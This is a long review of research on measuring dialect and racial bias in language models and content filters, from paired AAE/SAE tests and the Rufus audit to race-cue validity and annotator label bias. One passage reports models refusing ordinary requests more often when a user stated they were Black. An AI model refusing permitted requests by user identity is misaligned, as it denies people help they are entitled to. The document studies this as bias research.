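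These controls are strong evidence that AAE grammar itself triggered negative associations in GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. The evidence is weaker for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the single-feature, scrambling and other-dialect tests did not include them. None of the controls isolates the effect of profanity. Dropping every pair with unequal swearing and recomputing the verdicts would check this directly.

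### Testing a shopping assistant

Harvey and colleagues propose a different kind of test. They choose a chatbot that people use, collect questions its users might ask, rewrite them in several dialects, and compare the quality of the answers. The test measures a quality-of-service harm, so what the system associates with AAE speakers doesn't affect the result if it answers their questions equally well.

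They prefer that speakers of each dialect write the questions, but accept a program called Multi-VALUE as a cheaper substitute. Multi-VALUE applies grammatical rules to SAE text, using a database in which 84 linguists recorded how common 235 features are in 51 varieties of English. It always inserts a feature that the dialect requires, and inserts a rare one 30 percent of the time.

A case study audited Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app, using questions that Amazon had published as examples. Each question appeared in Standard American English (SAE) and five other varieties: African American English (AAE), Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. Each version was then written in four ways: unchanged, in lower case, without punctuation, and with typing errors. This helped separate the effect of dialect from that of formality, because an informal AAE question could be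 compared with an equally informal SAE one. The audit used 720 prompts in all.

The researchers recorded whether each answer was wrong and whether Rufus expressed uncertainty or asked for clarification. Rufus was wrong significantly more often for AAE, Indian and Singaporean English than for SAE. The researchers traced many of the errors to zero copula, the omission of "is" or "are." Rufus answered questions about a particular product incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases when the verb was included and in 25 of 36 when it was missing. When asked "this here jacket machine washable?", Rufus offered links to other jackets instead of checking the one on the page.

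An audit that finds a specific fault like this gives a developer something to fix. A question without its verb looks like a list of search terms, so the likely cause has little to do with stereotypes. Shoppers of any background who type in fragments might have the same problem, but AAE speakers would have it even when writing complete sentences in their own dialect.

The absence of a difference is harder to interpret, because Multi-VALUE alters questions more for some dialects than for others. It left many Chicano English questions identical to the SAE originals, so Rufus was unlikely to do worse on them. It changed some Appalachian questions so heavily that the researchers discarded and regenerated them.

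### Four ways to obtain AAE text

Researchers who need the same content in two dialects can convert Standard American English (SAE) text into African American English (AAE), or the reverse. Each method controls some factors but not others.

| Source of the AAE text | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules applied to SAE | Shows exactly which features changed | Covers little vocabulary and can combine features oddly |
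| LLM translation from SAE | Produces fluent text cheaply | May exaggerate or imitate the dialect |
| Rewriting of SAE by AAE speakers | Uses speakers' own knowledge of the dialect | Is slow, and ties speakers to someone else's content |
| Existing tweets | Uses words that people chose for themselves | Needs an SAE counterpart, and covers only informal writing |

Researchers disagree about whether to use LLMs or rules to translate text into African American English (AAE). Harvey and colleagues advise against LLMs because they have exaggerated dialect features in earlier studies. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, reject rules because the results are often incoherent and hard to understand. They instead gave an LLM instructions covering 11 grammatical features. AAE speakers rated the realism of its output at 7.97 out of 10, compared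 with 7.62 for an earlier LLM translator. Because both translators were LLMs, this comparison doesn't show whether LLMs work better than rules.

Zhou and colleagues converted thousands of exam and logic questions into AAE and gave both versions to seven models. The accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model, fell from 85.3 to 71.1 percent on social science questions and from 80.4 to 68.7 percent on humanities questions. On a set of logic puzzles, it fell only from 63.8 to 62.0 percent.

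Some of the drop could come from meaning lost in translation. When the researchers translated the AAE questions back into SAE, 93.7 percent matched the originals in meaning. If that rate holds for every subject, lost meaning could explain at most 6.3 points of the 14.2-point fall in social science, even if every mismatch turned a right answer into a wrong one. The remaining 8 points or so could reflect either the dialect itself or the models' difficulty with an unusual kind of text, because people seldom write exam questions in AAE.

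Some smaller datasets rely on AAE speakers to rewrite text, which avoids using an LLM's imitation of the dialect. For ReDial, a 2025 dataset by Lin and colleagues, speakers rewrote about 1,200 reasoning questions in AAE. For *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, speakers instead started with 346 AAE texts and wrote counterparts to them. But a study with only a few hundred texts has little power to detect small effects.

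The available evidence doesn't show which way synthetic text biases the results. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research suggesting that synthetic AAE understates the effects of real dialect. But a test could overstate those effects if an LLM exaggerates the dialect.

### Translating there and back

That concern led to REAL-AAE, the dataset that accompanies *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*. It contains tweets from TwitterAAE, which Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated into SAE and back. If little was lost in translation, the original and the back-translation should mean the same thing.

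The checks on quality are better than in most earlier work. Three native AAE speakers examined 2,000 examples, and the paper's abstract reports "91.3% semantic agreement." This is how often all three gave the same answer about whether the meaning had survived, though it is easy to misread as the share of translations that preserved the meaning. The three speakers were also members of the research team, and none came from the South.

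The main test asks a model to label the sentiment of each version as positive, negative or neutral. The simplest score is how often the AAE tweet and its SAE translation get the same label, but a poor translation could lower that score even if the model treated the dialects alike. The researchers therefore introduced conditional Dialect Group Invariance:

cDGI = P( *y*<sub>AAE</sub> = *y*<sub>SAE</sub> | *y*<sub>AAE</sub> = *y*<sub>back</sub> )

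Here *y* is the model's label for the original tweet, its SAE translation or its back-translation. The score counts only tweets where the original and the back-translation got the same label and most annotators judged the back-translation natural. Suppose 800 tweets meet both conditions and 680 of them keep that label in SAE translation. The cDGI is 680/800, or 0.85, and the 120 tweets whose labels changed are the evidence of dialect bias.

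The six models were open-weight systems released in 2024 and 2025, with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The third column below is calculated from the paper's other published figures and assumes that they cover the same tweets.

| Model | Same label, AAE and SAE | Same label, AAE and back-translation | cDGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Phi-4 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Mistral | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
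| Phi-3 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The paper concludes that translation errors explain little of the disagreement, and the table supports this for the first four models. Their labels changed much more often when a tweet was translated into SAE than when it was reworded in AAE. The two models at the bottom of the table have the worst scores, and their labels changed about as often between two AAE versions as between AAE and SAE. They seem to give unstable answers to this task whatever the dialect, and the condition in the formula doesn't fully correct for that, because two unstable answers sometimes match by chance. A useful baseline would be to translate SAE tweets into different SAE wording and count how many labels change.

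The back-translation check also compares only the two AAE versions, so it can miss changes in the SAE version. In one example, the translator turned three uses of a swear word into "nonsense." If it restored the swearing when translating back to AAE, the original and the back-translation would match, and the tweet would pass. The model might then label the SAE version less negative because it was more polite. In another example, the translator corrected the spellings "Im" and "Upp." Harvey and colleagues' criticism of the human translators therefore applies to the machine translator too.

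The paper's other main result is that all six models gave SAE continuations a higher probability than AAE ones on average, even after a passage in AAE. The effect was strongest for tweets with constructions such as negative concord, which suggests that grammar matters. But spelling may also explain some of the effect, because unusual spellings are harder to predict in any dialect.

### Rating two tweets side by side

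Most of these tests show a model one text at a time, whereas an employer may ask it to compare candidates. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-8B rated tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness, laziness and articulation. They were given either a single tweet or an AAE tweet next to its SAE version.

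They measured the difference with Cohen's *d*:

*d* = average of (SAE score − AAE score) / standard deviation of those differences

When tweets appeared one at a time, the SAE versions got better ratings on almost every trait. For articulation, *d* was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models, while for determination it was below 0.2. The effects generally grew when the tweets appeared side by side, with *d* rising by 52 percent on average in DeepSeek-V3.

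A larger *d* can mean either a bigger gap or a more consistent one. If the average gap stays at 0.5 points while its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5, *d* doubles. Kondapally and colleagues also calculated the average absolute difference within pairs, and this often grew too, so consistency alone does not explain the increase. But the increase did not appear reliably in other versions of Llama, so the paper's title is broader than its evidence.

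The study also reuses the 2,019 pairs that Harvey and colleagues criticized. With single tweets, the largest gaps were in articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, the traits that corrected punctuation and spelled-out acronyms would most likely affect. Putting the versions side by side draws attention to all their differences, including formality and swearing. The prompts also asked about the tweet, not its author, so a low rating for articulation may partly reflect the punctuation.

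Despite these objections, an audit that scores applicants one by one could underestimate the harm in a system that ranks them, if comparing applicants increases a model's penalty for informal writing and the increase hurts AAE writers more. Real applicants don't submit two translations of the same message, so a more realistic test would compare different applicants with equally good answers, some in AAE and some in SAE.

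### From dialect to race

Even a perfect pair of texts would show only how a model reacts to AAE. Many Black Americans use little or no AAE, or use it with friends but not in a job application, and some people who aren't Black grow up speaking it. Harvey and colleagues conclude that an audit using text from Multi-VALUE provides evidence of bias against text in AAE. They say that text by human writers may support a claim about bias against Black Americans, but this depends on who the writers are.

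Hofmann and colleagues defend the link to race by pointing out that listeners identify AAE speakers as Black more often than chance, and that the models' associations resemble old stereotypes about Black people. This makes race a plausible part of the explanation. But AAE and SAE also differ in prestige, so comparing them changes race and prestige together.

In a study described in Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), Abdullah and Orji tried to help separate the effects of prestige and race. They wrote 260 sets of sentences in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and had ten LLMs judge the writers as possible tenants, neighbors and roommates. If prestige drives the judgments, the models should rate writers of Nigerian Pidgin below writers of Nigerian Standard English, although both varieties suggest a Nigerian writer. If race drives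 them, writers of Nigerian Standard English should rate below writers of SAE, although both varieties are standard. That second gap could also reflect the writer's nationality. Orji argues that any difference must come from the dialect because the sentences have the same meaning, but the dispute over the paired tweets shows that sentences can match in meaning and still differ in tone.

A Black applicant who writes a cover letter in SAE gives the model no dialect cue, so a dialect test can't predict how the model will score that letter. The same applicant may be at a disadvantage if the employer also feeds the model social media posts or an interview transcript that contain AAE. To estimate how much of the harm falls on Black applicants, an auditor would need to know who uses AAE in the kind of text the system reads.

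## Do different signals of race give the same answer?

An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot treats Black and white users alike could signal race by giving the chatbot users' names, writing to it in African American English (AAE), or stating each user's race. If all three methods measure the same bias, their results should agree, a property called convergent validity.

Tonneau and colleagues, whose comparison of name lists came up earlier, tested this on a large scale. They started with 501 questions about health, salary or law and expanded them to 14,440 by varying details such as the symptom or the city. In one, a user with two days of unexplained weight loss asks whether to see a doctor. The right answers don't depend on the user's race. The researchers then signaled race in four ways:

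- **Name.** A note before the question gives the user's first name, such as Tyrone.
- **Stated identity.** The note says, for example, that the user is a Black male.
- **Dialog history.** The question follows an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person who had reported their race.
- **Dialect.** GPT-5 nano rewrote the question in AAE, and a native speaker checked the result.

This produced 14.8 million prompts for two small open models, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and for GPT-5.2, a much stronger commercial model from late 2025.

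### How similar the changes were

The researchers measured the effect of each cue against the same question with no cue:

change = average answer with the cue − average answer without it

If a model recommends a salary of $90,000 with no cue and an average of $91,000 with Black names, the change is $1,000. Each cue has one such change per question. If two cues work in the same way, their changes should have a correlation close to 1 across questions.

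| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists, same race | 0.99 |
| Dialog histories from different collections, same race | 0.92 |
| Names and stated identity, same race | 0.84 |
| Dialog history and other kinds of cue, same race | 0.70 |
| AAE and other kinds of cue, Black users | 0.49 |
| Black and white users, same cue | 0.98 |

The average was 0.66 across different kinds of cue for the same race, compared with 0.98 between Black and white users with the same cue. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that how a prompt signals race affects a model more than which race it signals.

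The changes in a model's answers would correlate even if the racial cues had no effect, because each change is measured from the same no-cue answer. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so the no-cue answer contains some chance error, and subtracting it puts that error into every change.

Suppose no cue has any effect, and let *v* be the variance due to chance in one answer. For each question there are 100 versions with a Black name from a given list, so the variance of their average is only *v*/100. Two name lists would then correlate at

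*v* / (*v* + *v*/100) = 0.99

There is only one AAE version of each question, so its correlation with a name list would be

*v* / √[(*v* + *v*/100)(*v* + *v*)] = 0.70

The reported 0.99 between name lists could therefore appear even if names had no effect. But the 0.49 for AAE is below the 0.70 expected by chance, and the 0.70 for dialog history is below the 0.99 expected by chance for cues with 100 versions each. Those cues must have changed the answers in their own ways. Because the flaw makes cues look more alike than they are, it strengthens the finding that they differ but weakens the evidence that any two agree. Using a separate run of the no-cue questions as the baseline for each cue would remove the problem.

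As with names, the 0.98 correlation between Black and white users may arise because adding any cue shifts the answers in the same way. A more direct test would subtract the answer for white users from the answer for Black users on each question, then check whether these differences correlate across cues.

### How often the verdict changed

Tonneau and colleagues measured bias by dividing the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users. If 72 percent of Black users and 70 percent of white users get advice from a model to see a doctor, the ratio is about 1.03. The table lists the lowest and highest ratios that any cue produced.

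| Task | GPT-5.2 | LLaMA-3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.993 to 1.077 | 0.983 to 1.025 | 1.001 to 1.075 |
| Law | 0.959 to 1.024 | 0.950 to 1.000 | 0.984 to 1.063 |
| Salary | 0.999 to 1.018 | 0.994 to 1.015 | 0.920 to 1.006 |

In eight of the nine task-model pairs, the researchers found a sign reversal, meaning that two cues had ratios on opposite sides of 1 and their 95 percent confidence intervals did not overlap. The exception was OLMo on the health task.

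Many of these reversals are small. For LLaMA on law, the highest ratio rounds to 1.000, so Black users do worse or about the same, depending on the cue. For GPT-5.2 on salary, the lowest ratio is 0.999, a difference of about $90 on a $90,000 salary. Only three of the nine pairs have gaps of at least 1 percent in both directions: LLaMA on health, and GPT-5.2 and OLMo on law.

The study also reports that 23 of 71 single-cue results (32.4 percent) disagreed with the majority of cues for the same task and model. Tonneau and colleagues say that an audit with one cue would get the direction of the gap wrong this often, but their count has three possible verdicts: favoring Black users, favoring white users, and parity. If most cues show a small gap, a parity result counts as a disagreement even though it doesn't point in the opposite direction.

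The majority verdict also favors names, because most pairs had eight sets of cues and three of these were name lists, which behave almost identically. Weighting cues by precision instead gave the same 32.4 percent, but this method gives the most weight to the cues with the most data, which again include names.

### Problems with the comparison

The researchers compared Black names with white names, but they compared African American English (AAE) with the original questions in Standard American English, not with a dialect associated with white speakers. Any reaction to nonstandard English therefore counted as a racial gap. They argue that a white regional dialect would have introduced differences of region and class. That is true, but it would also have shown how much of the reaction was specific to AAE.

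This can't explain all the disagreement. Dialect disagreed with the majority in six of the nine pairs. Without the dialect results, 17 of the remaining 62 results (27 percent) would still disagree with the majority, assuming the majority verdicts stayed the same.

A clear signal that someone is white can be hard to create even without dialect. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) added names, group memberships and other cues to résumés and asked four models to identify each applicant's group. The models recognized the Black versions at least 98.5 percent of the time but the white versions only 8 percent of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Race gaps in the salaries estimated for these applicants were less consistent across models than gender gaps.

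Tonneau and colleagues also told the models to answer only "yes," "no" or a number. This makes millions of answers easy to compare, but it rules out hedging, follow-up questions and explanations. The restriction could exaggerate bias if a slight change in a model's leaning turns a "no" into a "yes," or hide bias that would show in the tone or quality of an explanation.

Studies with longer answers suggest that the answer format did not cause the disagreement between cues. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to write a sentence in response to each prompt. The models refused more often when the prompt stated that the user was Black, but less often when the request was written in AAE.

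Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, used seven models and included a writing task. They signalled race, gender and age through names, stated identities and conversation histories, each in two forms. Raw answers correlated across cues at 0.91 to 0.96. These figures are higher than most of Tonneau and colleagues', partly because raw answers depend heavily on the question. For example, a surgeon gets a higher salary recommendation than a cashier whichever cue is used.

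Weeber and colleagues found that conclusions about group differences depended on how the user's identity was signalled. Stating it in the user's own message produced significant group differences in 20 of 24 combinations of task and characteristic, compared with nine for real conversation histories and only one for names in the system's instructions. On the writing task and a task about judging who was at fault in a dispute, conversation histories reversed the Black–white pattern found with stated identity. The study used only five names and five conversations per group, so one unusual conversation could have had a large influence on the results.

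### Why cues might disagree

Tonneau and colleagues propose two mechanisms. Cues may differ in how strongly they signal race, and they may also change other features of the text. To measure signal strength, they gave each model the same prompts and asked it to classify the user as Black, white or unknown. Among the other features, they focused on reading level, using a formula that estimates the US school grade needed to understand a text. The table shows how often each model correctly identified Black users and how much each cue changed the reading level from the no-cue grade of 6.1.

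| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 | Change in grade level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% | +1.6 |
| AAE | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% | −0.7 |
| Names | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Dialog history | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% | +4.5 to +5.1 |

Most tests with implicit cues used ones that the models seldom identified as Black when prompted. But a model may associate a name with Black people without identifying it as Black, so these identification rates could understate how strongly the cues signal race.

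The researchers then estimated how a model's answers varied with the race it inferred, the race the cue was meant to signal, and the reading level. GPT-5.2's salary recommendations were an estimated $1,239 higher for users it inferred were Black than for users it inferred were white. The difference by intended race was only $238. Inferred race was a significant predictor in seven of the nine pairs, and reading level in all nine.

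With about five million prompts per task, even tiny effects can be statistically significant. For LLaMA, these regressions explained less than 5 percent of the variation in answers. The names that lead a model to infer that someone is Black may also differ from other names in age, class or rarity, so the $1,239 isn't necessarily an effect of race.

OLMo provides better evidence that the two mechanisms can operate separately, because its behavior changed with dialect even though it showed no sign of having inferred race. It never classified an AAE writer as Black, yet AAE lowered its salary recommendations by 8 percent and made it about 8 percent more likely to recommend a doctor.

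Conversation histories used to signal race can also differ in topic. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) placed advice questions after real conversations and compared many possible influences on three models' answers. Topic was generally the best predictor. For example, talking about luxury travel raised salary recommendations, while talking about a job search lowered them. The largest statistically significant salary gap between groups, such as races, age groups or genders, was $571, compared with up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

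Groups talk about different topics, so a model that responds to topic can disadvantage a group without inferring who belongs to it. For example, younger users discussed job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that accounting for topic reduced the influence of users' demographics by about 14 percent, so topic explained only part of that influence.

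### Names raised hireability and dialect lowered it

Törnberg's *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* shows the sharpest contrast between cues. It tested 19 LLMs between January and March 2026, collecting over 4 million yes-or-no judgments about short texts, including whether the person was hireable. Black names raised the share of "yes" answers by 3.1 percentage points compared with white names, while African American English lowered it by 30.5 points compared with Standard American English. Each effect had the same direction in all 19 models.

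The effect of AAE was significant in 14 individual models, while the effect of Black names was not significant in any. But the dialect experiment supplied only about 144,000 of the judgments, and its hireability result is based on 15 pairs of introductions. Repeatedly asking 19 models about these pairs makes the estimates for those texts more precise, but it doesn't show how the models would treat other texts.

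The AAE penalty may also be unusually large. Each prompt contained ten texts, drawn at random from both dialects, so models could usually compare AAE with SAE. Kondapally and colleagues found that such comparisons tend to increase dialect bias. The name experiment changed one word, while the dialect experiment changed grammar and spelling throughout an introduction. A model that scores formal writing as a job skill would penalize the dialect change more, regardless of any associations it has with race.

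Törnberg used an embedding model to measure how closely common names were linked to phrases such as "African American person," then tested the names that were closest to one group and furthest from the others. Names chosen this way are more likely to signal race to an LLM, but less typical of the names people have. The Black list mixes Jaylen and Denzel with older names such as Bessie and Mable.

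The texts contained almost no information about fitness for a job. In one, the person says only that they enjoy quiet moments at home and like routine. An employer would normally consider qualifications too, which could make either cue matter less.

### Did training correct the most visible test?

Törnberg suggests that developers trained models to avoid the bias that is easiest to spot. Anyone can swap Emily for Lakisha and notice a lower score, but a penalty for dialect is harder to see. Training might have overcorrected for names without removing dialect bias or most stereotypes. In the same experiment, Black names still lowered ratings of self-discipline in 18 of the 19 models.

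Changes between generations of models fit part of this account. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of applications that differed only in having a Black or white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved white-named applicants 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names, and nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. But the study included only one model from the older generation, and training was not the only thing that changed after 2023.

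Comparing a model before and after post-training is more informative. In post-training, developers teach a model that can already predict text to follow instructions and behave acceptably. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten such pairs using job candidate profiles that stated race. Post-training increased the advantage of Black candidates by 413 percent, but the percentage is large because the starting advantage was close to zero. Across all the post-trained models, Black candidates were 8 percent more likely to be selected than otherwise identical white candidates.

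Before post-training, qualifications also had little effect on the models' output, so their small racial gap may only reflect poor performance on the task. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), which also compared models before and after post-training, found a much smaller shift toward Black applicants, with the coefficient rising by 0.015 from −0.003.

These studies support the claim that post-training moved models toward favoring Black applicants when names or statements signal race. They don't show that developers were correcting for name tests in particular, and some of Törnberg's own results are hard to reconcile with that explanation. Such a correction would probably be largest for Black names, which feature in the best-known hiring experiments, but Arab names raised hireability by 0.076, more than twice as much as Black names, and Hispanic names had almost no effect (−0.001).

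Kondapally and colleagues found that telling a model a text was in AAE often increased the penalty, another result that a simple account of visibility doesn't predict. Perhaps training made models careful about race but not about dialect, even when someone names the dialect. A better test would give the same models both names and AAE, before and after post-training. If Törnberg's explanation is right, the gap for names should change far more than the gap for dialect.

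### One bias or many?

One reading of this evidence, which Tonneau and colleagues favor, is that a model responds one way to Black names, another to AAE, and another to a statement that someone is Black. If so, the model has no single racial bias, and it is a mistake to ask which cue measures its true bias.

The other reading is that a model does have a general response to race, but single cues measure it badly. For a cue *c*, this can be written as

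gap<sub>*c*</sub> = *s*<sub>*c*</sub> × *B* + *e*<sub>*c*</sub> + noise

where *B* is the model's response to a person it takes to be Black, *s*<sub>*c*</sub> is how strongly the cue signals race, and *e*<sub>*c*</sub> is the effect of everything else the cue changes.

Suppose *B* is +10 points. Stating the person's race has a signal strength of 1 and no side effects, so the gap is +10. A name with a strength of 0.1 gives a gap of +1. AAE has a strength of 0.15, which adds 1.5 points, but if the model also takes off 5 points for informal writing, the gap is −3.5. The gap differs in both size and direction between cues even though *B* is the same each time, so we can't use sign reversals to determine which interpretation is right.

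Researchers could try crossing the cues by stating that every user is Black and writing half the questions in AAE and half in SAE. Under the second reading, any remaining dialect gap would come from side effects, because the prompt already states the user's race. If that gap were −5 and the ordinary dialect gap −3.5, the racial signal would account for the difference of 1.5. Dividing 1.5 by the signal strength of 0.15 would give a *B* of 10.

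If names, dialect and stated identity all gave about the same *B*, that would be good evidence for a single response to race. If the estimates still differed widely after researchers accounted for noise and side effects, the first reading would be more plausible. The test needs a good measure of signal strength, and a model's guess about a user's race may not be one. Measurements inside the model might help show whether different cues activate the same representation.

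The existing data offer only weak evidence on whether different signals give the same answer. When Tonneau and colleagues analyzed AAE questions alone, LLaMA recommended salaries $11,057 lower when it inferred that the user was Black. Across all cues, the same inference was associated with salaries $427 higher. Opposite signs would be hard to reconcile with a single *B*, but the AAE analysis compared different questions with each other, and the model may have inferred that users were Black more often in questions about lower-paid jobs.

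### Using several cues

Both readings give auditors a reason to use more than one cue, as Weeber and colleagues and Tonneau and colleagues recommend. Tonneau and colleagues add that the cues should be ones people actually use and that researchers should report each result separately, along with the range. An average could hide a benefit from names and a penalty for dialect. A second name list helps check the choice of names, but it is not a second kind of cue.

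Tonneau and colleagues also recommend auditing each cue before drawing conclusions about race. Researchers should check how strongly it signals race to the model, how it changes the language, and which other social characteristics it suggests. Neplenbroek and colleagues' results imply that when the cue is a dialog history, researchers should also check its topic.

The choice of cues should depend on the system. A résumé screener usually sees names, while a chatbot that remembers past conversations may have months of a user's writing. An auditor who knows how common each cue is can estimate its overall effect without deciding whether a single racial bias exists. Suppose 20 percent of a system's Black users have names that raise their scores by 1 point, and 30 percent write in AAE, which lowers their scores by 4. If the effects add up and nothing else matters, Black users lose an average of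 1 point:

0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −1

A name test alone would have reported a benefit.

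## Whose judgments supply the labels?

Most of the tests described so far compare a system's outputs with each other. To measure how often a system is wrong about each group, a researcher also needs the right answers. For a content filter, these usually come from annotators, who read each post and label it offensive or not. The filter learns from some of the labeled posts, and the researcher tests it on the rest. If the annotators misjudge one group's posts, the filter can learn their mistake, and the test will count that mistake as correct.

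Suppose annotators label 100 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 100 in Standard American English (SAE), and 10 tweets in each set are actually offensive. The annotators label every SAE tweet correctly. In the AAE set, they identify the 10 offensive tweets but also label 18 harmless ones offensive because they misread the dialect. Filter A copies the annotators' labels exactly, while Filter B flags only the tweets that are actually offensive.

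| Results on the AAE tweets | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets flagged | 28 | 10 |
| Agreement with the labels | 100% | 82% |
| Harmless tweets flagged | 18 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

Both filters match every SAE label. A researcher with only the labels will report that Filter A is perfect in both dialects and that Filter B misses 18 of the 28 "offensive" AAE tweets. The researcher will therefore miss a real bias in Filter A and find an apparent one in Filter B.

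### Early evidence from hate speech filters

Two 2019 studies reported something like this in widely used data. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets labeled by paid online workers and estimated each tweet's dialect with the model behind TwitterAAE. The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely it was to be labeled "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.35).

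They then trained a classifier on each collection and calculated its false positive rate, the share of tweets without a given label that the classifier wrongly gave that label.

| Training data | Label | False positives, AAE | False positives, white-aligned | Accuracy, AAE | Accuracy, white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,783 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| 99,996 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% | 81.4% | 82.7% |

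The first classifier was more accurate on AAE even though it wrongly flagged 46.3 percent of the AAE tweets that lacked the "offensive" label. This is possible because few AAE tweets lacked that label. The classifier made errors on 5.7 percent of all AAE tweets, so at most 5.7/46.3, or about 12 percent, of them can have lacked it. A classifier that called every AAE tweet offensive would have been right at least about 88 percent of the time.

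The 46.3 percent false positive rate also depends on the labels that the study calls into question. Of 1,000 AAE tweets, about 880 would be labeled "offensive", and the classifier would wrongly flag 56 of the other 120. If 100 of the 880 were actually harmless and the classifier flagged them all, the correct rate would be 156/220, or 71 percent.

Annotators may not be the only cause of this bias. The researchers who built the first collection found tweets by searching for terms from a database of hate speech. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) explains that this search picked up too much AAE because AAE speakers used some of the terms often. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that a classifier may learn to associate AAE with abuse even if every label is correct.

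Sap and colleagues also ran the first classifier on new tweets. On average, it gave AAE tweets a 38.7 percent probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5 percent for white-aligned tweets. Among people who had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0 percent for Black authors and 13.5 percent for white authors. The ratio between groups was 2.1 by dialect but 1.5 by self-reported race, as one would expect if many Black authors write little AAE.

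Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five collections, including the two above, and ran them on tweets by users whose language the TwitterAAE model had linked to Black or white neighborhoods. The table shows one category from each collection.

| Who labeled the training data | Category | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
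| Feminist and anti-racist activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Online workers in the US | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| A research team | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Online workers, 48% in Venezuela | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

Across all categories, Black-aligned tweets had significantly higher rates in nine of 11 comparisons.

### When nobody knows the true rate

These are rates of flagging, not of error. A filter could flag one group more often because that group's posts are more often offensive. If *p* is the share of a group's tweets that are really offensive, *t* the share of offensive tweets the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, then

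share flagged = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Suppose a filter catches 80 percent of offensive tweets and wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless ones, regardless of who wrote them. If 18.6 percent of Black-aligned tweets and 4.5 percent of white-aligned tweets were really offensive, the filter would flag 17.3 percent of Black-aligned tweets and 6.5 percent of white-aligned ones. An unbiased filter with these error rates would therefore produce the gap only if offensive tweets were about four times as common among Black-aligned tweets as among white-aligned ones.

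Davidson and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out a difference in true rates. Sap and colleagues assume that neither dialect is more toxic on average, and say checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms about profanity. More labels of the same kind wouldn't settle the question, because the labels themselves are in doubt.

A partial check is to see how much of the gap comes from particular words. Davidson and colleagues found a reclaimed racial slur in 2.25 percent of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15 percent of white-aligned ones, and a sexist insult in 1.7 and 0.5 percent. If the filter flagged every tweet with either word, the two words would add about 3.3 points to the gap. The classifier trained on US workers' labels had a total gap of 13.8 points, counting both "offensive" and "hate speech." Most of that gap must therefore have come from something else, possibly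 including other swear words.

Comparing matched phrases can reveal errors without requiring researchers to know how often each group is offensive. Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company Alphabet, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95 percent. Speakers of African American English understand the second sentence as harmless, so the high score is an error. But a single pair doesn't show how common such errors are.

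Little direct evidence exists about moderation by current LLMs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) supports its account of the penalty for AAE with studies of human annotators and older classifiers from 2018 to 2022. LLMs may behave differently. Törnberg's LLM annotators rated AAE writers as less hireable, but Haq and Saldías found that two models refused requests less often when they were written in AAE. Neither result measures how often an LLM moderator wrongly removes an AAE post, so the false positive rates from 2019 should not be quoted as describing today's systems.

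### Telling annotators about dialect

If annotators mislabel AAE because they don't recognize it, telling them the dialect might help. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets, using different workers for each set of instructions. One group saw only the tweet. A second also saw its likely dialect and was advised to treat this as a clue to the author's race. A third was asked to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

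| Information given | Offensive to you? | Could offend anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced workers' ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race significantly reduced their ratings of whether it offended them.

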